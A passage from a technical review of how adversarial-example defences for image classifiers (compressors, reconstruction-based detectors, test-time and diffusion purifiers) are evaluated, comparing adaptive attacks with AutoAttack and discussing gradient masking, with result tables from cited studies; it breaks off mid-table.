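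Their attack on the compression model (ACM) maximises the mean squared error between an image and the compressor's version of it. The printed formula uses the self-reconstruction error, but a large distortion raises both errors by nearly the same amount. Their other attacks target the label. One is PGD with gradients through the whole defence, and another is BPDA with a U-Net that they trained to imitate the compressor. For compressors with an adjustable setting, they also tried gradients from a different setting.

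The figures below are ImageNet accuracies in percent, at a budget of 8/255 with 10 steps:

| Compressor | No attack | ACM | Strongest attack on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 64.75 | 0.24 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 51.63 | 4.98 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 55.37 | 6.65 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 36.96 | 8.60 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 49.35 | 21.18 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.67 | 0.02 |

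On the first five compressors, ACM lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points, while the strongest attack lowered it by 37 to 70. Both attacks had the same budget, but ACM used it to increase distance.

The Hyperprior result needs a different explanation. PGD through this compressor's own gradients left accuracy at 78.72%, and Räber and colleagues did about equally well with random numbers in their place. ACM depends on the same gradients, so it may have failed to distort the image. BPDA with a U-Net avoided those gradients and reduced accuracy to 0.02%. This is gradient masking, and a tester who used only the compressor's own gradients would have ranked the weakest of these defences first.

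### Why realistic reconstructions were harder to attack

Räber and colleagues separate two qualities of a reconstruction. Distortion is the average distance between an image and its reconstruction, which is the reconstruction error on unattacked images. Realism compares whole collections of images:

realism = −d(distribution of reconstructions, distribution of natural images),

where d measures how far apart two distributions are. A compressor can lose the exact texture of a tree's leaves and invent a plausible one. The result looks like a photograph, although pixel by pixel it may be further from the original than a blurred version would be.

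Designers can train a compressor to favour realism, and CRDR has a setting for it. In the table, CRDR keeps 21.18% accuracy under attack with high realism and 8.60% with low realism. Some of that gap exists before any attack, since the high-realism version has a higher clean accuracy. Realism still appears to help, because the two versions keep about 34% and 19% of their clean accuracy, respectively. MRIC, another adjustable compressor, gave a similar result. It kept 21.10% accuracy with high realism and 12.20% with low realism, from clean accuracies of 63.06% and 52.80%.

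The attacks in that comparison were short. On 5,000 of the images, Räber and colleagues ran PGD on CRDR for up to 400 steps, again at 8/255:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14 | 62.02 |
| 10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
| 100 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 7.46 |
| 400 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

The realistic version stays ahead throughout, but its lead shrinks from 16 points to 5. Its accuracy falls by nearly three quarters between 10 and 400 attack steps, and is still falling at 400.

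Räber and colleagues argue that the remaining difference does not come from gradient masking. They note that CRDR fails almost completely at 16/255, where 400 attack steps left 1.30% accuracy even with high realism, so its gradients cannot be useless. They also measured how rough the loss is around attacked images. The standard deviation was 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism, so realism did not make the loss rougher. It was only 0.054 for the classifier alone, so both versions of CRDR make the search harder than it is on an ordinary network, and better attacks may lower the accuracy of both further.

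Realism did not help classifiers that were already robust. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR before eleven leading networks from RobustBench, accuracy fell for all eleven. They also re-examined their earlier work, in which compressing an image repeatedly had seemed promising, and found that much of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

### What each combination of error and accuracy would mean

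A direct comparison of the three kinds of attack would run AutoAttack, Feature Attack and an adaptive attack on the same restorer, with the same images and budget, and record both the restoration error and the robust accuracy after each. The two studies above stop short of this: You and colleagues measured error without an attack, and Räber and colleagues compared their attacks by accuracy. But it is possible to work out in advance what the results could support. Taking AutoAttack as the baseline, another attack could come out in four ways:

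| Restoration error | Robust accuracy | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Lower | The other attack gives the better estimate of robust accuracy. The extra error may be the reason, but the averages do not prove it. |
| Larger | Higher | The other attack moved the output mainly in directions that the classifier ignores. AutoAttack's figure stands. |
| Smaller | Lower | The other attack gives the better estimate, and it found a shorter way across the decision boundary. |
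| Smaller | Higher | The other attack was weaker on both measures. This may be due to a poor search, so it does not count in the defence's favour. |

The restoration error helps to explain how an attack worked, but it cannot overrule the count of wrong labels.

The average reconstruction error can also be higher for an attack that breaks fewer images. Suppose one attack produces an error of 1 on nine images and 31 on a tenth, for an average of 4, and another produces an error of 3 on all ten. If each label changes once the error passes 2, the first attack breaks one image and the second breaks all ten. A tester should therefore report the error separately for images that the attack broke and images that survived.

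The tester can check whether the size of the error matters, or only its direction, by adding a random change to the clean image with the same length as the error from a successful attack, r(x′) − x. If the classifier still gives the right label, the size alone did not cause the failure.

Feature Attack measures its progress with a different distance, computed on the classifier's features after the image is restored. A small error in the restored pixels can produce a large change in those features. Feature Attack could therefore leave a smaller restoration error than AutoAttack and still be the stronger attack.

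### Detectors that compare an image with its reconstruction

The defence in *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) depends on both errors. A decoder network rebuilds the image from features in the classifier's hidden layers. If the self-reconstruction error is too large, DAFAR rejects the image. Otherwise the classifier labels the reconstruction, which works only if the restoration error is harmless.

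The idea is that an attack strong enough to disturb the features will also spoil the reconstruction, and that reconstruction will remove a weaker one. On 1,000 handwritten digits, PGD moved the features by an average distance of 96.44, compared with 36.13 for random noise of the same strength, so the effect again depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

Combining a detector with a restorer limits the attacker further. If the detector accepts only images with a self-reconstruction error of at most θ, then by the triangle inequality the restoration error of an accepted image is at most θ + ‖x′ − x‖. If that sum is below m/L, no attack can both pass the detector and change the label. This condition is hard to meet because θ must be large enough to accept ordinary images, and m/L is usually tiny.

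DAFAR caught every FGSM attack on handwritten digits at every strength tested, and it rejected only 0.16% of clean digits. On CIFAR-10 it rejected 3.49% of clean images and missed some of the weakest attacks. But Liu and colleagues mainly considered attackers who know the classifier but not that the defence exists, arguing that software makers keep such details secret. Under the white-box threat model used for most defences, the attacker would also lower the self-reconstruction error, and these detection rates do not measure how well DAFAR would detect such attacks.

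*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) had already described an attack of this kind against its own detector. The detector uses a capsule network, in which each class has a group of outputs, called a capsule, that records how strongly the class is present and details such as its position. A decoder rebuilds the image from the capsule of the predicted class. If an attack makes the network label a 4 as a 9, the decoder works from the capsule for 9, and its reconstruction is usually a poor match for the image of the 4. The detector rejects images whose reconstruction error is above a threshold, which also rejects 5% of clean images.

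Their Reconstructive Attack alternates between two moves at each step:

1. Change the image to raise the classifier's loss, with step size c · β.
2. Change it to lower the self-reconstruction error, with step size c · (1 − β).

After each step, the attack brings the image back within the perturbation budget. Qin and colleagues tuned β, which balances the attack's two aims, for each network and dataset. They counted an attack as undetected only if it produced the wrong label and passed the detector.

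On handwritten digits, standard PGD produced the chosen wrong label on 86% of images, but the detector caught all of them. The Reconstructive Attack produced the wrong label on only 50.7%, but 33.7% of all images were both misclassified and undetected. The Reconstructive Attack would therefore seem weaker if only wrong labels were counted, even though it was the only one of the two to get past the detector.

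For comparison, Qin and colleagues built the same kind of detector on an ordinary network, with a decoder that used the whole of the last hidden layer. The table gives the percentage of images that got the chosen wrong label, followed by the percentage that also went undetected:

| Dataset | Capsule network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50.7 / 33.7 | 95.5 / 71.2 |
| Small pictures of clothing | 53.7 / 29.8 | 94.6 / 88.4 |
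| Photographed house numbers | 82.0 / 79.2 | 99.5 / 99.3 |

The capsule network did better on all three datasets, but on house numbers its detector caught almost none of the successful attacks. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is partly because two colour photographs can be far apart in Euclidean distance and still look alike, so a threshold on that distance separates attacked images from clean ones less well.

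They strengthened the detector a year later. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, kept the threshold and added two checks. One rejects an image if the capsule of some other class gives a closer reconstruction than the capsule of the predicted class. The other classifies the reconstruction and rejects the image if the label differs from the original prediction. The loss for getting past all the checks is

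α₁ · (error of the predicted class's reconstruction) − α₂ · (average error of the other reconstructions) + α₃ · (cross-entropy between the reconstruction's label and the prediction).

The minus sign means the attacker has to make some reconstructions worse while making one better. This attack gave fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images the chosen wrong label at 8/255, even without counting detection. Its success rate reached 100% once the budget passed 50/255, so the attack worked as intended at large budgets.

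Many of the undetected images no longer looked like their original class. When Qin and colleagues asked people to label them, they often chose the same wrong class as the network. The paper calls such attacks deflected. A reconstruction from the capsule for 9 can match an image closely if the attack has made the image look like a 9. Standard scoring still counts the network as wrong, because it assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label. The study is evidence that this assumption can fail on the house-number images, where the budget was 16/255.

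Some attackers may instead try to raise the detector's score so that it rejects harmless images. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) covers both aims for the smoothing defence described earlier. The strongest attack on the label, a feature-matching attack, left 69.71% accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images. The strongest attack on the rejection step made the defence reject 50.8% of images, a failure that accuracy on accepted images would not reveal.

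### Defences that reduce their own reconstruction error

*Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) describes a purifier that changes an incoming image step by step until its self-reconstruction error is similar to that of a clean image. An attacker who knows this can add the error to the attack's loss and keep it small before purification begins, which leaves the purifier little to correct. The paper reports that this attack worked to some extent and that the altered pixels lay mostly along edges, where changes had little effect on the error.

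Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023) used the same principle in DRAM, a defence for ImageNet described in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*. A masked autoencoder is a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. DRAM hides some patches, has the network predict them and measures the mean squared error between the predictions and the real patches. This self-reconstruction error covers only the hidden parts of the image.

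To detect attacks, DRAM tests statistically whether the reconstruction errors could have come from clean images. With a threshold that also rejected 20% of clean images, it detected about 82% of attacked images on average over eight attacks, but only 57% for one of the ℓ2 attacks. To repair an image, it runs PGD in reverse, searching for a small change that lowers the error, and then classifies the result.

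| Attack | Ordinary network | With DRAM | Adversarially trained network | With DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.0 | 21.34 | 20.38 | 23.21 |
| AutoAttack | 0.10 | 22.4 | 16.08 | 24.84 |

After DRAM repaired the attacked images, their reconstruction errors were again close to those of clean images. But the ordinary network's accuracy on them was only between 13% and 42% across the eight attacks. DRAM had made the images easier to fill in without making most of them easy to classify, as one would expect from a method that minimises the self-reconstruction error and has no access to the restoration error.

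The attacks in the table are also weaker tests than readers might expect from their names. Tsai and colleagues computed the adversarial examples on the classifier alone and then passed them to DRAM. The 22.4% figure is therefore accuracy against examples that AutoAttack made for an undefended network, without searching for ways to defeat DRAM's repair.

They did design a defence-aware attack, which maximises

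cross-entropy of the classifier on x′ − λ · (masked autoencoder's error on x′).

With λ at 0, this is an ordinary attack on the classifier. As they raised λ to 6, the attack fooled the classifier less often, and they concluded that an attacker cannot easily defeat both parts at once. But the loss computes cross-entropy on the image before repair, while DRAM takes its final label from the repaired image, so the attack does not target the complete defence.

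Tsai and colleagues also write that DRAM's robust accuracy was highest when λ was zero. If they mean accuracy after the repair, raising λ made the whole defence less accurate even though it weakened the attack on the bare classifier. Their result would then support the defence-aware attack.

A more direct test would run the repair on x′, compute the cross-entropy on the repaired image and use its gradient to update x′. BPDA could approximate the derivative of the repair step, and EOT could average over random choices of hidden patches. The effect may well be large. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) examined an earlier purifier that also minimises a label-free loss, and the purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

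Newer purifiers still take reconstruction error as their objective. *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes one that minimises the expected reconstruction error and reports 69.08% accuracy under BPDA, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier result it cites. The designers gave the attacker the purifier's random seed, so the attack faced a deterministic defence and randomness could not hide a weakness. But the attack took only 20 steps. On the realistic version of CRDR, accuracy under PGD fell from 24.36% after 10 steps to 10.86% after 50, so a longer attack on PurSAMERE could also lower its accuracy.

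## Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack compared on defences that act at test time

DRAM and similar purifiers run a search on every image before they classify it. The many steps can make gradients vanish or explode, and many of these defences are also random, so they often break both of AutoAttack's assumptions, that gradients are useful and that outputs are repeatable. Each run is also slow, sometimes hundreds of times slower than the classifier alone, and a tester who has time for only a short attack gets a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

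Testers often avoid these problems by attacking the static model, which is the classifier without the test-time step. They run AutoAttack on it and pass the resulting images to the complete defence. This transfer attack does not optimise the images against the test-time step, which is the part the tester wants to evaluate.

The static model is also the natural baseline. If its robust accuracy is 60% and the complete defence's is 58%, the test-time step adds computing time without improving robustness.

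### Nine defences tested in 2022

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) is a case study of nine defences that act at test time. Seven change the image before classifying it, and the other two, SODEF and closed-loop control, change the network's internal values. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 except for closed-loop control, which was tested at 2/255. The RayS attack uses only the predicted label.

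| Defence | What it does at test time | Slowdown | Attack in the case study | Designers' figure | Case study | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes features through a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | APGD, transferred | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the output of each layer | 59× | APGD with BPDA | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| HD | Raises the loss summed over all classes | 46× | APGD with BPDA and EOT, transferred | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
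| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the first prediction | 8× | RayS | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| SOAP | Makes two views of the image agree | 518× | APGD with BPDA | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ | Makes the image look clean to a second network | 4× | APGD | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| AID-purifier | Makes the image look clean to a detector | 40× | APGD with BPDA | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Reversible attacks | Lowers a loss that needs no label | 407× | APGD with BPDA and EOT | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
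| ADP | Adds noise and removes it | 176× | APGD with EOT | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Every defence did worse than its designers had reported. Five of them (SODEF, HD, anti-adversary, AID-purifier and reversible attacks) used a static model that was already robust, and none improved on it. The other four did better than their static models, which had almost no robustness, but only ADP gained more than 6 points.

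Four defences scored below their static models. All these figures are upper bounds, so we can conclude that a defence weakened its network only if the static model's figure is close to the true one. This is a reasonable assumption for adversarially trained networks, on which standard attacks work well. But SODEF, HD and reversible attacks were behind by 2 points or less, which is at most 20 images in a test of 1,000. On two other networks, HD and the static model were almost level (59.2% for both on one, and 45.2% against 45.0% on the other). On these figures alone, only AID-purifier, which was 5.5 points behind, clearly weakened its network.

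### How the attacks got through

The best attack differed from one defence to the next, although all the ingredients came from earlier research.

The anti-adversary defence takes the classifier's first prediction and changes the image to make the classifier more confident in it. Apart from rare numerical errors, this cannot change the label, so the defence has the same adversarial examples as its static model. It still looked more robust than the static model in its designers' tests because very high confidence makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The high confidence also causes numerical problems for Square Attack, which compares scores. RayS doesn't use scores, and after 10,000 queries it left 66.6% accuracy with or without the defence. Croce, Gowal and colleagues also ran APGD on the static model and tested the resulting images on the defence. Accuracy was 63.7% for both, a tighter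 upper bound than the 66.6% in their summary table.

The designers of closed-loop control argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because an attacker would have to force the defence's corrections to zero and the gradients would be too hard to compute. Croce, Gowal and colleagues avoided both problems by letting the defence compute its corrections, treating these as constants and taking the gradient through the final pass only. On a network they had trained, PGD with 20 steps left 34.5% accuracy when it attacked the static model and 9.5% when it used the new gradient. APGD lowered accuracy further, to 5.6%.

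SOAP purifies an image in five steps at each of eleven strengths and keeps the version with the lowest loss. Ordinary BPDA would use only the gradient at the final image. The case study's attack averaged the gradients at the intermediate and final images, which pushes the whole purification path towards a wrong label.

ATLD+ makes one differentiable repair step. Its designers tested it with AutoAttack images transferred from static models, and its accuracy appeared to be 65.07%. Croce, Gowal and colleagues changed the code so that gradients could pass through the repair step. APGD with cross-entropy and targeted DLR losses then reduced accuracy to 12.6%. AutoAttack also uses APGD with these two losses, so its search method was probably adequate, and the original test overestimated robustness because it attacked static models rather than the defence with its repair step.

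### The "reversible attacks" defence

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, started from the observation that attacks on a classifier also raised a contrastive loss that the attacker had not targeted. This loss came from a small network trained on the classifier's features to recognise whether two altered views, such as a crop and a recoloured copy, came from the same image. The loss needs no class labels, so a defence can compute it on any incoming image.

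The defence therefore searches for a second change r that brings the loss back down:

minimise contrastive loss of (x′ + r), with no colour value in r above 16/255.

It takes 40 PGD steps, then classifies x′ + r. The repair may be twice as large as the attacker's change.

Mao and colleagues computed attacks on six adversarially trained static models and passed the images to the defence. The results for the model with the highest score under AutoAttack were, in percent:

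| Attack on the static model | Static model | With the defence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 62.30 | 64.64 | 2.34 |
| PGD, 200 steps | 62.22 | 64.44 | 2.22 |
| C&W, 200 steps | 60.90 | 63.83 | 2.93 |
| AutoAttack | 60.22 | 67.79 | 7.57 |

C&W lowers the correct class's logit while raising the runner-up's. Mao and colleagues reported that the 67.79% ranked first on a CIFAR-10 leaderboard for AutoAttack. But in the table, AutoAttack was the strongest attack on the static model and the weakest on the defence, which is a warning sign. The same reversal appeared on all six networks.

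*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* explains why. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the static model already mislabels it or no component attack finds an adversarial example. On a robust static model, this applies to most of the test set, so the defence received mainly clean images. PGD always returns an altered image. Even when it fails to change the static model's label, it usually moves the image closer to the decision boundary, and the repair step may then accidentally push it across.

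Here is an invented example with 100 images, in which both attacks break the same 30 on the static model:

| Result on the static model | Images | From AutoAttack | Correct after repair | From PGD | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 10 | Unaltered | 1 | Altered | 0 |
| Attack succeeds | 30 | Altered | 9 | Altered | 7 |
| Attack fails | 60 | Unaltered | 58 | Altered | 57 |
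| Total | 100 | | 68 | | 64 |

AutoAttack altered only 30 of the 100 images. Its goal is also met once the label changes, so its successful images may lie only just past the decision boundary, where a small repair can restore the correct label.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues reproduced the effect. The defence had 67.0% accuracy on images that AutoAttack made against the static model, close to the published 67.79%. Its accuracy was 63.9% against a version of APGD that also attacked only the static model but always returned its worst image. The static model alone had 59.4% accuracy under that attack, so the defence still appeared to add 4.5 points. The gain disappeared when they attacked the complete defence. APGD with BPDA, averaging over 16 random draws, reduced accuracy to 58.4%. With the random draws fixed, it reduced accuracy to 56.4%, so randomness contributed only about 2 points.

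Two features of this test may have favoured the attacker. The published code takes the comparison images for the contrastive loss from the same batch as the attacked image, and the attacker could alter the whole batch. The batch was also smaller than the original (50 images instead of 512) because computing power was limited. To check the effect of sharing a batch, Croce, Gowal and colleagues wrote a version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker. In that version, the defence did not improve on the static model even under the transfer attack.

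Mao and colleagues had also tried a defence-aware attack, which maximised

classifier's loss on x′ − λ · (contrastive loss on x′).

Raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced the benefit of the repair but also weakened the attack on the classifier. They concluded that λ = 0, which ignores the defence, was the attacker's best choice, and used it in their remaining tests. As with DRAM, the formula measures the classifier's loss before the repair, while the defence takes its label afterwards. They also offered a proof that the extra information raises the upper limit on classification accuracy, but this does not mean that the defence reaches that limit.

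The returned-image fault also affected other defences in the case study. On the same 1,000 test images, SODEF kept 60.9% accuracy against transferred AutoAttack images and 52.2% against APGD images that were always the ones with the highest loss. HD kept 69.2% and 65.9% in the corresponding tests, which both used APGD. Croce, Gowal and colleagues recommend transferring every altered image, including those that failed to fool the static model.

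### Diffusion purification and its gradients

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Diffusion purification starts from the incoming image instead. It adds a limited amount of noise to mask the attacker's change, removes the noise step by step, and passes the result to a classifier. The best-known version is DiffPure, introduced in 2022.

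The formula for adding noise is

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The models usually have 1,000 noise levels, and on CIFAR-10 DiffPure goes up to level 100. With a common noise schedule, a is then about 0.90, so the noisy image is 0.95 times the original plus 0.32 times the noise. If colour values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise has a typical size of about 41 levels out of 255. The attacker's change is at most 8.

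Adding more noise hides more of the attack but also more of the image. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) raised the noise from level 100 to level 150 in a version with five denoising steps. Clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%, while robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02%.

Removing the noise can take 100 calls to a large network, each of which works on the output of the one before. To compute an exact gradient in the usual way, a program has to store the intermediate results of every call, and this can take an impractical amount of memory. Testers have four ways around the problem:

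- BPDA avoids computing a gradient through the denoising steps.
- The adjoint method solves a second equation backwards to recover the gradient, which saves memory. The result is exact in theory, but in practice it inherits the errors of the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes an exact gradient through this shorter process and uses it against the full defence.
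- Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others when it needs them. The gradient is exact, but the attack takes longer.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, introduced the surrogate process and compared it with older methods. Li and colleagues used checkpointing. The choice of gradient had an enormous effect on DiffPure's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

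| Gradient | Tester | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Lee and Kim | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| Exact, with checkpointing | Li and colleagues | 45.83% |

Li and colleagues ran 200 PGD steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. With 100 network calls per purification, that is 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 calls per image. Using 40 draws left 45.64%, and using 400 steps left 46.16%, so a longer search of the same kind brought no further gain. They present their attack as a clear improvement on Lee and Kim's, for which they list 51.13%, but Lee and Kim's own table gives 46.84% for DiffPure, and both teams' results vary by more than a point from run to run. Lee and Kim's surrogate, which needs less computation, may therefore be almost as good.

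Other purifiers lost more when Lee and Kim replaced BPDA with gradients computed through the defence. GDMP, which steers the denoising so that the result stays close to the input, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

AutoAttack was adequate for SODEF once Lee and Kim corrected the gradient, with no other change to the attack. SODEF's designers had run AutoAttack with the adjoint method and reported 57.76% robust accuracy, compared with 53.69% for the static model. Lee and Kim computed gradients directly through the defence, and robust accuracy fell to 49.28%. This is more than 4 points below the static model, and is stronger evidence that SODEF reduces robustness than the 52.2% from the 2022 case study.

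### AutoAttack against PGD with averaged gradients

Against random purifiers, an attack's strength depended on more than a good gradient. Lee and Kim compared AutoAttack with PGD with EOT on two such purifiers, ADP and DiffPure, and PGD with EOT reduced accuracy further in all four tests. The table also includes results from the 2022 case study. All figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, and the ℓ2 budgets assume colour values between 0 and 1.

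| Defence | Budget | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 59.53 | 33.48 | Yes |
| DiffPure | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 63.60 | 46.84 | Yes |
| ADP | ℓ2, 0.5 | 79.57 | 73.32 | Yes |
| DiffPure | ℓ2, 0.5 | 81.70 | 79.45 | Yes |
| SODEF | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 60.9 | 52.2 | Yes, both transferred from the static model |
| SODEF | ℓ2, 0.5 | 66.8 | 58.2 | Yes, both transferred from the static model |
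| Reversible attacks | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 67.0 | 58.4 | No, AutoAttack saw only the static model |
| ATLD+ | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 65.07 | 12.6 | No, designers' transfer test against a direct attack |

The figure for ADP is close to the one in the case study, where APGD with 10 steps and 200 draws per step reduced accuracy to 33.7%. The two results come from different teams using different attacks, and both are less than half the 69.71% originally reported for ADP.

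Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers. They advise computing gradients through the full purification process where memory allows, and through the surrogate otherwise.

Square Attack, the AutoAttack component meant to catch misleading gradients, is little help here. Li and colleagues ran it for 5,000 steps on classifiers of photographed house numbers. It lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 95.56% to 67.23%, but DiffPure's only from 93.93% to 92.15%. DiffPure's randomness probably makes many of Square Attack's comparisons wrong.

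### One wrong answer from a random defence

AutoAttack's "rand" version already averages gradients, so something else must explain its poor results on random purifiers. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a bug that makes this version overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. After they fixed it, AutoAttack gave results similar to PGD's but took much more computation.

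AutoAttack can produce such an overestimate because it sets an image aside after one wrong label. This is safe for a deterministic network, which will repeat its mistake, but a randomised defence may mislabel an image once by chance and then label it correctly on most later runs.

Suppose that a tester attacks 100 images with two components. For every image, the first component finds a version that fools the defence on 30% of runs, and the second finds one that fools it on 60%. The defence labels unaltered images correctly 90% of the time. AutoAttack checks each version once:

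| What happens | Images | Version returned | Expected correct on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label after the first component | 30 | The first component's | 21.0 |
| Wrong label after the second component | 42 | The second component's | 16.8 |
| No wrong label | 28 | Unaltered | 25.2 |
| Total | 100 | | 63.0 |

If the tester runs the returned images through the defence again, robust accuracy is 63%. It would have been 40% with the second component's versions. AutoAttack kept the weaker version of 30 images because of one lucky result, and discarded the stronger version of 28 images because of one unlucky result.

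Counting the images still classified correctly during the attack produces a different error. Only 28 images passed both checks, which would put robust accuracy at 28%, but no available version of the images brings accuracy that low on new runs. Averaging gradients fixes neither error, so the tester also has to classify each candidate many times, keep the one the defence misclassifies most often, and measure the final accuracy on new runs.

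If Lee and Kim's AutoAttack runs had the fault that Liu and colleagues report fixing, much of the 17 to 26 point gap at 8/255 came from how the program selected images. PGD's search may then be no better than APGD's.

### How much depends on secret random draws

Liu and colleagues measured how much a diffusion purifier relies on keeping its random draws secret from a white-box attacker. They used a model that adds noise once at the start and again during each denoising step, and gave the attacker some or all of the exact values:

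| Random values the attacker knows | CIFAR-10 accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| The starting noise | 45.41% |
| The noise in the denoising steps | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Robust accuracy fell by nearly two thirds when the attacker knew every random value the purifier used. This suggests that diffusion purification doesn't work mainly by washing out the attack with its starting noise, which is the usual explanation. The purifier adds the same noise whether or not the attacker knows the values, so accuracy should have stayed high. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers mostly make it hard to find the most effective change to an input, and remove little of that change once an attacker has found it.

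It is less clear whether this protection counts as gradient masking, because there may be no single change to an image that works for most draws of the random values. Liu and colleagues looked for one by fixing 128 draws and attacking them all together. The loss rose much less than when they attacked one known draw. This suggests that a change that defeats one draw often fails on others, so some of the protection is real as long as the draws stay secret. But they used a single-step attack on 128 images, and a longer search might find a change that works for more draws.

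Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If an altered image still gets a wrong label after purification on 30% of runs, an attacker who can submit it five times has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, of getting at least one wrong label. Robust accuracy measured with one run per image does not reflect this risk.

Short attacks make random purifiers look stronger than they are. Liu and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy was 69.04% under 20-step PGD with one random draw per step, and 55.96% with ten draws. It fell to 48.93% under their longest attack, which used 200 steps and 20 draws per step. On ImageNet, an attack of that length on 1,024 images took about seven days on eight graphics cards, so few designers are likely to run one on every version of a defence.

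### Purifiers compared with adversarially trained networks

*ADBM* is named after its model, a diffusion model that Li and colleagues trained further for purification. An ordinary diffusion model learns to remove only random noise, while ADBM learns to recover the clean image from one that contains both random noise and an attacker's change.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a single denoising step,

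average squared restoration error ≤ T · (1 − a)/a · (training loss),

where T is the noise level at which purification starts. At level 100, the factor in front of the training loss is about 11.5. The error would therefore reach zero if the training loss did. In practice the loss stays above zero, and it is an average over the changes that ADBM saw in training, while an attacker can search for different ones.

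They compared ADBM with DiffPure and with adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. The table includes the adversarially trained network with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy, and the figures are percentages:

| Defence | Attack | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | AutoAttack | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure | PGD with EOT | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
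| ADBM | PGD with EOT | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

DiffPure and ADBM were tested against the same attack, so their results can be compared directly. ADBM scored 2.5 to 5.5 points higher, although each ℓ∞ figure has a standard deviation of about 2 points over three runs on 512 images.

The purifiers and the adversarially trained network faced different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues argue that testing each kind of defence with the strongest attack known for it is more informative than using AutoAttack on both. The difference in attacks has little effect on the ℓ∞ result, where the adversarially trained network leads by 23 points. A stronger attack on the purifiers could only increase that lead, and AutoAttack's figure for ordinary adversarially trained networks is usually close to the best known.

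The purifiers lead by a wide margin under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets. Training used only ℓ∞ attacks for the adversarially trained networks and ADBM, and no attacks for DiffPure. Here a better attack on the purifiers would reduce their lead, so this result depends more heavily on PGD with EOT having closely estimated their true robust accuracy.

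## Why an adaptive attack can be weaker than a fixed one

In most of the comparisons so far, the attack built for the defence reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack or plain PGD did, but this is not guaranteed. Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker decide what to aim at. The attacker still has to express that aim as a loss and find images within the perturbation budget that have a high loss, and either step can go wrong.

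If an adaptive attack only ties with a fixed one, the defence may be robust, because the fixed attack may already have found nearly all the adversarial examples. But if the adaptive attack leaves much higher accuracy on the same images, it has missed adversarial examples that the fixed attack found, and the strength of the defence cannot explain why.

### The joint loss

A common way to write an adaptive attack is to add a second term to the classification loss:

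maximise L(f(x′), y) + λ · A(x′) over all images x′ within the perturbation budget.

L is the classification loss, A measures how well the image evades the defence, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The defence-aware attacks on DRAM and on the "reversible attacks" defence had this form. It suits attacks on a detector, where the image must be both misclassified and accepted. If the defence returns only a label, the attacker just needs to change that label, and the second term is useful only if it helps to do so.

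The two terms share one budget. PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, so a colour value that the two terms pull in opposite directions can serve only one of them. In this invented example, the budget is 8 and the gradients stay constant:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Change in L | Change in A |
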